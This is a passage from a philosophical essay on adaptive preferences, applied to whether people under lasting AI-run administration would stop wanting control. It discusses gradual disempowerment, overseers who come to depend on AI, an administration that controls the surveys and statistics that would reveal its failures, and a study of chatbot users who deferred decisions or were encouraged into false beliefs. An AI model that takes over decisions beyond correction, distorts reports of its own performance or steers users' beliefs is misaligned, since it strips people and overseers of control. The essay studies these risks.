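Even a perfect test for adaptation would not show that adapted people are harmed. Elster's main argument on this point concerns the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that villagers before it would have chosen to stay as they were, and that their happiness averaged 7 out of 10. Industry makes people richer, but it also leads them to want more than they can get, so their average falls to 6. They would not go back, and they want even more industry.

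A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the options can't say whether this was progress, because the villagers preferred the village and the townspeople prefer the town. A utilitarian who adds up happiness must say that industry was a mistake, since happiness fell from 7 to 6. Elster finds this unacceptable because the townspeople are frustrated partly because they are no longer resigned, and a small loss of happiness can't always outweigh a large gain in autonomy. He writes that nobody wants to solve social problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers."

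Something similar may have happened in the American army of the 1940s, where soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches that offered better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton thought good chances had raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests instead that when promotion became common enough, soldiers stopped telling themselves it wasn't worth having. He concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate, and that the difference matters, because a utilitarian could reasonably disregard frustration that comes from unrealistic hopes.

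By this argument, if a home gives its residents a council and they become less satisfied with the food, the manager should not conclude that the council has failed. But Elster grants that people released from adaptation may have lower welfare, and says only that they gain autonomy. A resident who was happy last year and now loses sleep over the menus could fairly ask why she should value her autonomy more than her welfare.

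### Learning to want little

The Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum think that contentment can hide harm as well as a loss of autonomy. They also consider a wider range of people than Elster, who, LibreTexts explains, described only one kind of adaptation. The people who worried Sen may never have felt the pain of wanting what they couldn't get, because they had never expected anything else.

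Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems possible. As an example, Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken soon after the Bengal famine, in which far more widowers than widows said they were in poor health, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that a widow's cheerful answer may be sincere but is a poor measure of her health, so a government should look at what people are actually able to do and be, which Sen called their capabilities.

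Nussbaum described women in a desert area of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water, yet had felt no anger about it. They began to demand better after a government programme encouraged them to think they were entitled to it. Nussbaum also listed capabilities that she thinks every society should guarantee. One is control over one's environment, which includes being able to take part in the political choices that govern one's life. Nobody has to use this capability, but a woman who isn't able to vote lacks something that Nussbaum thinks she is owed, even if she doesn't want to vote.

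Sen's argument works better for food than for control. A doctor can weigh an undernourished woman and show that she is in danger, whatever she says about it, but there is no comparable test for the harm of having no say. The closest evidence is that autonomy is associated with well-being, and the people in those studies almost all wanted autonomy. So Sen's argument shows that a contented answer doesn't prove that no harm has occurred, but it would take a further argument to convince someone who doubts that having a say is good for people who don't want it.

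### Is it a mistake to adapt?

Everyone adapts to some extent, often sensibly. Suppose a violinist fails every audition, takes a job in a school and comes to love teaching more than she ever loved performing. Her lack of options explains her new preference, but few people would say her happiness doesn't count.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences like hers are fully rational and worth pursuing. They differ from the fox's in that, roughly, the person stands by the preference when she thinks about it, as the violinist would. Bruckner acknowledges that it is hard to say how much thinking is enough. People can reflect for a while and still endorse something irrational, but nobody could meet a standard that required knowing everything about the alternatives. Someone who has lived for twenty years without a say may find it especially hard to imagine having one. The Chinese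 students who had ignored uncensored news might also have stood by their choice until Chen and Yang gave them a reason to read some.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Suppose two sisters are both content to let their husbands handle all the money. One used to want a share in the decisions and gave up hoping for it, while the other was never interested. If the arrangement is bad for the first sister because it leaves her helpless should her husband die, it is just as bad for the second. If it isn't bad for either, the first sister's change of preference seems to give no grounds for complaint. Sen could accept this, since contentment can be weak evidence of well-being even if adapted preferences aren't defective. Elster and Colburn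 could not, because they think the history of a preference affects how far it is the person's own.

Outsiders can be too quick to see adaptation, as the case of disability shows. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say they would not choose to be without their disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the habit of attributing such answers to adaptive preference, which lets people who have never been disabled overrule those who are. The panel surveys give reason to believe disabled people who say they are satisfied. Severely disabled people reported less satisfaction than moderately disabled people, which would not have happened if disabled people simply called any life good.

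The philosopher Serene Khader tries to identify preferences shaped by deprivation without dismissing the people who hold them. She considers a preference suspect when it gets in the way of a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved. A disabled man who has close friends and work he likes gives no grounds for suspicion, but a woman who thinks she deserves less food than her sons does. Even then, Khader thinks suspicion is a reason to talk to the woman and improve her circumstances, rather than to override her. An outsider may also have misread her. She may knowingly accept less food to keep the peace with a mother-in-law who pays for her daughter's schooling.

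*Adaptive Preferences* surveys what ordinary people think about a woman who puts up with domestic violence. According to the paper, some theories treat such a woman as irrational or lacking in autonomy, while others hold that accepting abuse can be a sound response to the alternatives she has. If she accepts it for that reason, she may be resigned to staying while wanting to leave as much as ever. The survey found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to the woman. This suggests that bystanders readily see adaptation, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

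With her list, Nussbaum avoids guessing what goes on in a person's mind, but she has to specify what a good life requires. Terlazzo argues that this lets Nussbaum show people only one of the two kinds of respect that an acceptable account needs to show. A resident who just wants to be left in peace with her crossword might feel disrespected if told that she lacks an essential human capability.

### Getting free by giving in

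Another argument against judging the loss by people's contentment concerns freedom, and it does not depend on knowing what is good for them. Suppose a woman faces two doors, A and B, and B is locked. If freedom means being able to do what one wants, she is unfree when she wants B, but she could free herself by learning to want A, even though B stayed locked. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought this was absurd. If freedom depended on satisfied desires, he wrote, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them." So for her to be free, both doors have to be open, including the one she doesn't want.

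Elster agrees that people can't become free by being conditioned to want less, or by unconsciously adapting their wants to what they can get. But he thinks someone who deliberately reshapes her own wants and then fulfils them has a reasonable claim to be called free, as the Stoics believed. Berlin accepted that learning to want only what one can get might make a person happier or more secure, but denied that it gave her any more political freedom.

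The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit extends Berlin's argument about locked doors to open doors that someone else controls. In his version, both of the woman's doors are open, but a doorkeeper could close either one whenever he liked. He is fond of her and leaves them open. If his goodwill were enough to make her free, she could free herself by flattering him, which Pettit thinks is as absurd as freeing herself by changing her wants. Pettit concludes that she is free only if no one has this power over the doors.

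Pettit calls her situation domination. One person dominates another when he has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no control over how he uses it, even if he never interferes. Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald lets her do almost everything she wants. He forbids her macarons, but she can hide those in her skirts. Nora is still dominated, since she has this freedom only because Torvald allows it. Laws also interfere in people's choices, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate anyone as long as the people living under them share control of the state.

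An obvious objection to Pettit's view is that it makes freedom matter even where nobody cares about it. If Nora is happy and Torvald will never change, it is hard to say what she is missing. Pettit's defenders can point to burdens that a dominated person may not notice, such as having to watch her master's mood. The care-home residents who praised the food to keep a good seat at dinner had that kind of burden. Pettit's defenders can also point out that Nora has no protection if Torvald does change. But someone could live under a master's power without ever worrying about his mood or flattering him, and the master might stay kind until he died.

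The remaining claim is that living at somebody else's mercy is bad in itself. The arguments about doors show that a person can't make herself free by adapting or by being charming. That is a claim about what freedom is, and it doesn't establish that unfreedom harms someone who is content with it. People's intuitions about whether it does vary with the example. Hardly anybody thinks that a kind owner makes slavery harmless, but far more people would accept that a frail woman has lost nothing important when a daughter she trusts takes over her affairs, even if she could not easily take them back.

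### A contented subject

Suppose a governor seized an island twenty years ago. He is honest and capable, he has never jailed an opponent, and nobody can overrule or remove him. Oda was thirty then. She hated the takeover and signed petitions against it for five years. Then she gradually lost interest, and at fifty she prefers his rule to an elected council. She would say the same in private, and she would find voting a nuisance.

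| View | Is Oda worse off today for having no say? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only satisfied wishes count | No | She still wants a say and hides it |
| Only contentment counts | No | She would be happier with a say |
| Elster | Perhaps not in welfare, but she has lost autonomy if her wish changed behind her back | She deliberately taught herself to accept his rule |
| Sen | Her contentment can't settle it | Evidence of what she is able to do and be |
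| Nussbaum | Yes, she lacks a capability that everyone is owed | She gets a vote, whether or not she uses it |
| Bruckner | Not because she adapted, provided that she stands by her preference | She disowns it when she thinks it over |
| Khader | Only if having no say gets in the way of her basic flourishing | She keeps her view under better conditions |
| Pettit | She is unfree, however kind the governor is | The islanders gain control over him |

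Oda's neighbour Per has the same opinion of the governor but never cared about politics, even before the coup. Elster would be suspicious of Oda's preference but accept that Per's is Per's own. Dorsey would say that if Oda's case is worse, adaptation isn't the reason. Nussbaum and Pettit would judge the two cases alike, since neither person can vote.

Suppose the governor holds free elections and Oda stays at home. By Nussbaum's standard she has gained what she was owed, and by Pettit's she is no longer at his mercy. If only her present wishes count, she has gained nothing. If she votes once out of curiosity and then wouldn't miss an election, defenders of the preference view can say that she was badly informed before. Many of them already count only informed preferences, which is their best reply to Elster. But this means they can't be sure Oda is unharmed just because she says so. They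 would need to know what she would want after trying elections, and she can't try them as long as the governor refuses to hold any.

### Harm to the contented, and the wrong of making them so

Even if Oda is no longer harmed, the governor wronged her when he took her vote. She wanted it then, and she spent five years wishing she had it back, which counts as a harm on every view in the table. Her later contentment doesn't undo that harm, just as a thief is still guilty if his victim eventually forgets the stolen ring. Nor can the governor defend the coup by saying that Oda now approves of it, because her approval is a result of the coup.

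How she became content also affects how he has wronged her. If she adapted on her own because it hurt to keep wanting a vote, he is to blame for the loss and only indirectly for the change in her. If he changed her on purpose, for example with broadcasts designed to make people lose interest in politics without noticing, he has wronged her a second time, even if the broadcasts made her happier. Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy and possibly welfare.

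Oda's daughter, born after the coup, is a harder case. She has never wanted a say, so no wish of hers was frustrated or reshaped, and nobody took away anything she had. The comparison with the fox fails here, because he wanted the grapes at first. If she has been harmed, it must be because a say is worth having even for people who have never missed it, as Nussbaum and Pettit believe in different ways. But the governor is still keeping from her something her mother had, and he can't show that she wouldn't want it, because he has arranged things so that she never finds out whether she would.

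He may also be wrong about how many islanders are like Oda. An election would irritate her for an afternoon at most, while any neighbour who had silently wanted one for twenty years would finally get it.

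## Would people stop wanting control under lasting AI-run administration?

Under AI-run administration, AI systems make decisions that the people affected have no practical way to change or remove. The islanders could outlive their governor, but such an administration might last much longer.

Suppose Karl's country moves towards AI-run administration over fifteen years. At first, software checks claims for unemployment benefit and recommends an answer, which an official signs. The software makes fewer mistakes than the officials, so they stop reading the files, and parliament eventually lets the software decide alone. It then takes over building permits, and later decides where the police patrol and whom they question. Elections continue and parliament still votes on the budget, but only the software can predict what a change would do, and in time nobody in parliament could draft an alternative.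 When the software stops Karl's benefit, he gets a clear letter within a minute. When he appeals, a second AI system replies just as quickly. Both systems are usually right. Like the patient whose nurse comes whether or not he rings the bell, Karl gets excellent service but has no control over it.

Governments have taken only small steps toward AI-run administration. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts. Rama can take the title away, and voters can remove him. In Britain, some members of parliament appear to use AI to help write their speeches. Employers have gone further, since software already assigns work and helps decide who loses a job, but workers can leave a job more easily than they can leave their country.

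No population has lived under the full version, so any answer about what people would come to want is a forecast.

### What earlier losses of control suggest

Whether Karl keeps wanting a say will depend partly on how well the software governs. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that people who had lived under successful autocracies came to prefer autocracy, so good results alone may not end his desire for control. But the software might govern better than any dictator has, and people with no complaints seldom ask who is in charge. Good results would probably make Karl think about control less often, but not make him refuse it if offered. Bad results would remind him of it if he could tell they were bad and knew what had caused them.

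Permanence is a stronger reason to expect acceptance, because people tend to rationalize a restriction once it looks certain. Once nobody remembers how to run a benefits office, AI-run administration will look about as certain as anything in politics. Even so, Karl could accept it and still want a say. Many people might also change their minds if a neighbouring country gave these decisions back to people, because the arrangement would no longer look permanent.

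Karl's country hands control to the software gradually, one task at a time and each for a sensible reason, so the loss has no date, unlike a coup or a move into a care home. People resist the loss of a freedom only if they notice it, so a gradual loss should provoke less anger. But not noticing a loss doesn't stop someone from wanting what he lost, and Karl might be furious if a journalist showed him what had changed over the fifteen years. Nearly all the evidence from care homes, prisons and coups concerns losses that people could date, which makes this part of the forecast especially uncertain.

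Karl would keep many more small choices than Margaret has. He could still pick his breakfast, his friends and probably his job. Kohn and Schooler found that people who use their own judgement at work come to value it more, so these choices may help sustain his wish to run his own life. They may do little to sustain his wish to share in running the country and, like the warehouse pickers' games, might even distract him from it.

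Other countries that still governed themselves would help keep the desire for control alive, as Pop-Eleches and Tucker suspect West German media did in East Germany. But AI could make such countries rarer. If governments that rely on AI grow richer and better armed, other governments will be under pressure to copy them, and a country that refuses may look poor and slow. Karl might then see self-government as something for countries that can't afford better.

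The strongest reason to expect the wish for control to fade is that Karl's grandchildren would never have voted in an election that mattered. As their generation replaced older ones, demand for self-rule could fall even if nobody changed their mind. They might not know what they were missing, like the students in Beijing who ignored free access to uncensored news. Those students came to want it after four months of encouragement, but in Karl's country the administration might run the schools and have no reason to encourage anyone.

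If the administration also runs the opinion surveys, the desire for control may seem to fade faster than it does. Chinese respondents expressed more trust in their government when asked directly than they appeared to feel in a list experiment, which is designed to hide individual answers. That method works only if people believe nobody can work out their answer, and they might not believe that of a system that handles their benefits and directs the police. Their answers could then be worthless even if the software reported them accurately. Discontented people who read that 95% of the public was content would each think they were almost alone.

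These features suggest that most adults who remembered governing themselves would keep some wish for a say, but fewer and fewer would act on it. The wish would fade over decades, mainly among people born later. This is a guess from partial comparisons, and the least certain part is how much those born later would learn from their parents.

### People who already let AI decide

Surveys mostly show how people feel before any handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the idea of giving AI ultimate control extremely unpopular with the general public. Williams is a critic of the idea, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also reports broad public support for more oversight of AI. Such answers don't reliably predict how people would feel ten years later. Some Americans became more positive about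 Donald Trump within days of his inauguration, and workers given an AI manager didn't behave as a survey about AI managers would suggest.

Chatbot use provides more direct evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, so the company was studying its own product. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions or take actions that ought to express the user's own values. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test to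 pass because the scale had only four levels.

Severe cases were rare, making up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations for each of the three risks. Moderate and severe cases together were more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they asked about software development (under 1%). In many of these conversations, users asked "what should I do" and accepted complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives. Some asked the AI to "think instead of me," and users seldom pushed back.

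Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The reason for the increase is unclear. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, which the researchers suggest could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

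Other findings suggest that users still wanted to decide for themselves. In 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some had sent messages it had drafted and immediately regretted them, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." Among the users who relied on the AI most heavily, some kept coming back after saying that they meant to act independently. They still wanted to make their own decisions, although their behaviour alone would suggest otherwise. But people who had come to believe something false with the AI's encouragement mostly went on believing it and expressed no regret.

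Because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, they could not see whether someone who asked for a script later wrote her own messages. To find out whether people return to their own judgement, researchers would have to follow the same users for years, take the AI away from some of them, and measure both how much they wanted to decide for themselves and how well they did. Chatbot users can also stop using the AI whenever they like, so by Elster's test, necessity can't have shaped their wish to defer. Their behaviour is evidence that people sometimes hand over decisions willingly, but it doesn't show what happens to people who can't take those decisions back.

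### Institutions that no longer need people

Karl's benefit arrives on time partly because his country needs people like him to work, pay taxes and obey the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why governments and economies have been responsive to people. States that depended on their citizens for money and soldiers had reasons to educate them and give them political rights. The paper suggests that this dependence may influence governments even more than voting does, though voting is more visible.

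AI could end the government's dependence on its citizens in several ways at once. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages, and the government would lose a reason to keep its citizens healthy and skilled. Machines could replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. The government might also predict protests and stop them before they began. And if AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, people might no longer understand the rules they lived under.

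Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and need to bargain less with everyone else. The comparison does not show that such a government must neglect its people. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was one before it found the oil, and its voters kept control of the money. Rich democracies also support millions of pensioners whose labour they no longer need. But pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old, so this example may show only that people whose labour is not needed can protect themselves as long as they keep some control.

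People could lose control without any AI system plotting against them. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose to faster competitors, and countries may fear falling behind their rivals. Trying to fix one problem can also worsen another. If AI took most jobs and the government shared out the profits, people would have an income but depend on the government for it.

Karl's country is the milder version of this future. Crime and corruption fall and public services improve, while elections continue but change very little. In the extreme version, governments serve their own ends and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the milder version could lead to the extreme one, and that the loss of influence could become irreversible.

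Critics doubt parts of this story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose power. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, argued in an October lecture that the process has gone more slowly than its believers expected. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks that a believer told five or ten years ago what AI can do today would have predicted far more unemployment. He conceded that he could be wrong, especially if companies run by AI start to beat those run by people.

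Kulveit and colleagues also argue that culture shapes what people want. Many earlier societies would have found it strange to put individual freedom at the centre of a good life. If AI systems produced most of the news, stories and advice, the wish for control might weaken without anyone intending it.

### When nobody asks for the decisions back

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needs its people will keep serving them only if they can make it, by voting, protesting or taking decisions back. People do these things only if they want to, so a population that had stopped wanting control would lose this protection too, after AI had already ended the government's need for them. That would be dangerous even if having no say does not harm contented people. Someone who thinks that Oda lost nothing on her island should still worry about what happens if the governor becomes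 cruel.

The problem is worse if the administration fails late, because by then too few people may want to take power back. In the invented country, 80% of adults want self-rule at first, and cohort replacement lowers the share to 50% after 45 years. Suppose that taking decisions back requires a majority, and that each year there is a 1% chance that the administration starts to serve people badly. There is then about a 64% chance (0.99^45) that the first serious failure would come after the majority had gone. With a 5% chance each year, the administration would get through 45 years only about 10% of the time, so people would usually discover the problem while most of them still wanted power back.

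A more reliable administration is safer in any given year, but the longer it works well, the less prepared people will be when it stops. The calculation assumes that a failure would not change anyone's mind, which is too pessimistic. A sudden cut in benefits would probably revive the wish for control in many people, as hardship has turned people against other governments. A slow decline might not, especially if the administration produced the statistics that would reveal it.

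One reply is that people need good results, and that an administration that keeps delivering them does not need safeguards. This is reasonable for tasks whose results anyone can judge, such as paying benefits on time, but harder to accept for budgets and policing, where people disagree about what a good result is. The reply also assumes that the results will stay good, while safeguards are meant for the case where they do not.

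Another reply is to keep the arrangement reversible. A law could, for example, end the software's authority every five years unless voters renewed it. Contented voters would probably renew it, but they would at least face the choice regularly, and someone would have to explain the alternative. But people would also need to be able to do the work again. A contribution to the discussion in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* notes that when AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss of human skill, and keeping people trained looks like a waste of money. People would therefore have to practise making decisions when practice seems least necessary. If Karl's country let officials decide every tenth benefit claim for practice, it would have to explain the extra mistakes to the people who suffered them.

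A country could also rely on a small group of human overseers who kept the wish for control on everyone's behalf. Kohn and Schooler's findings give some reason to hope this would work, but an overseer who approves 500 decisions a day uses very little judgement. Kulveit and colleagues warn that overseers may have to rely on yet more AI to understand what they are checking. Overseers might also adopt the system's view of the people they are supposed to protect, like the warehouse staff who began to see pickers as numbers. And if only the overseers could overrule the software, everyone else would live at their mercy, which Pettit calls domination.

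The wish for control may protect people only for a limited time. If a government could stop every protest before it started, Karl's wish would no longer threaten it and would mostly make him unhappy. So the wish matters most while people can still take the decisions back, which is also when the software is likely to be popular.

### The dispute of November 2026

People who build AI are already arguing about whether to hand decisions over. In an October lecture, a version of which he published in November as *The Silent Consensus*, Ball said the industry's "silent consensus" is that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people hold this view "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," and do not necessarily think it is good. If so, the industry may be rationalizing the outcome in advance, since people tend to judge an outcome more favorably once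 it looks likely.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a worker at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no other option. He sounds resigned, since he would still prefer something else. Others welcome the idea. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with them, and suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit." Teslo objects that it is hard to see at what point most of humanity would consent.

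The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported on views inside Anthropic for the news site Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken in favour of letting AI make the decisions where lives or safety are at stake. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if people made worse decisions.

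Rivals disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to Castro, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." He said the report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills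 quoted Amodei's complaint that rivals "repeat slogans like 'human control and agency'" without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but Karl's country shows how it could fail. Nobody there decided that AI should govern. The software took over checking claims, then permits, then patrols, each of which it did better than people. To keep the distinction, somebody would have to say which tasks add up to governing while voters still cared about the answer. Consent has the same timing problem. If people approve of the arrangement only after living under it for decades, their approval may be a result of it, like Oda's approval of the governor.

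On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." This goes further than promising to keep people in charge, because it would restrict the technology itself. Williams remained unconvinced by Amodei's denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.
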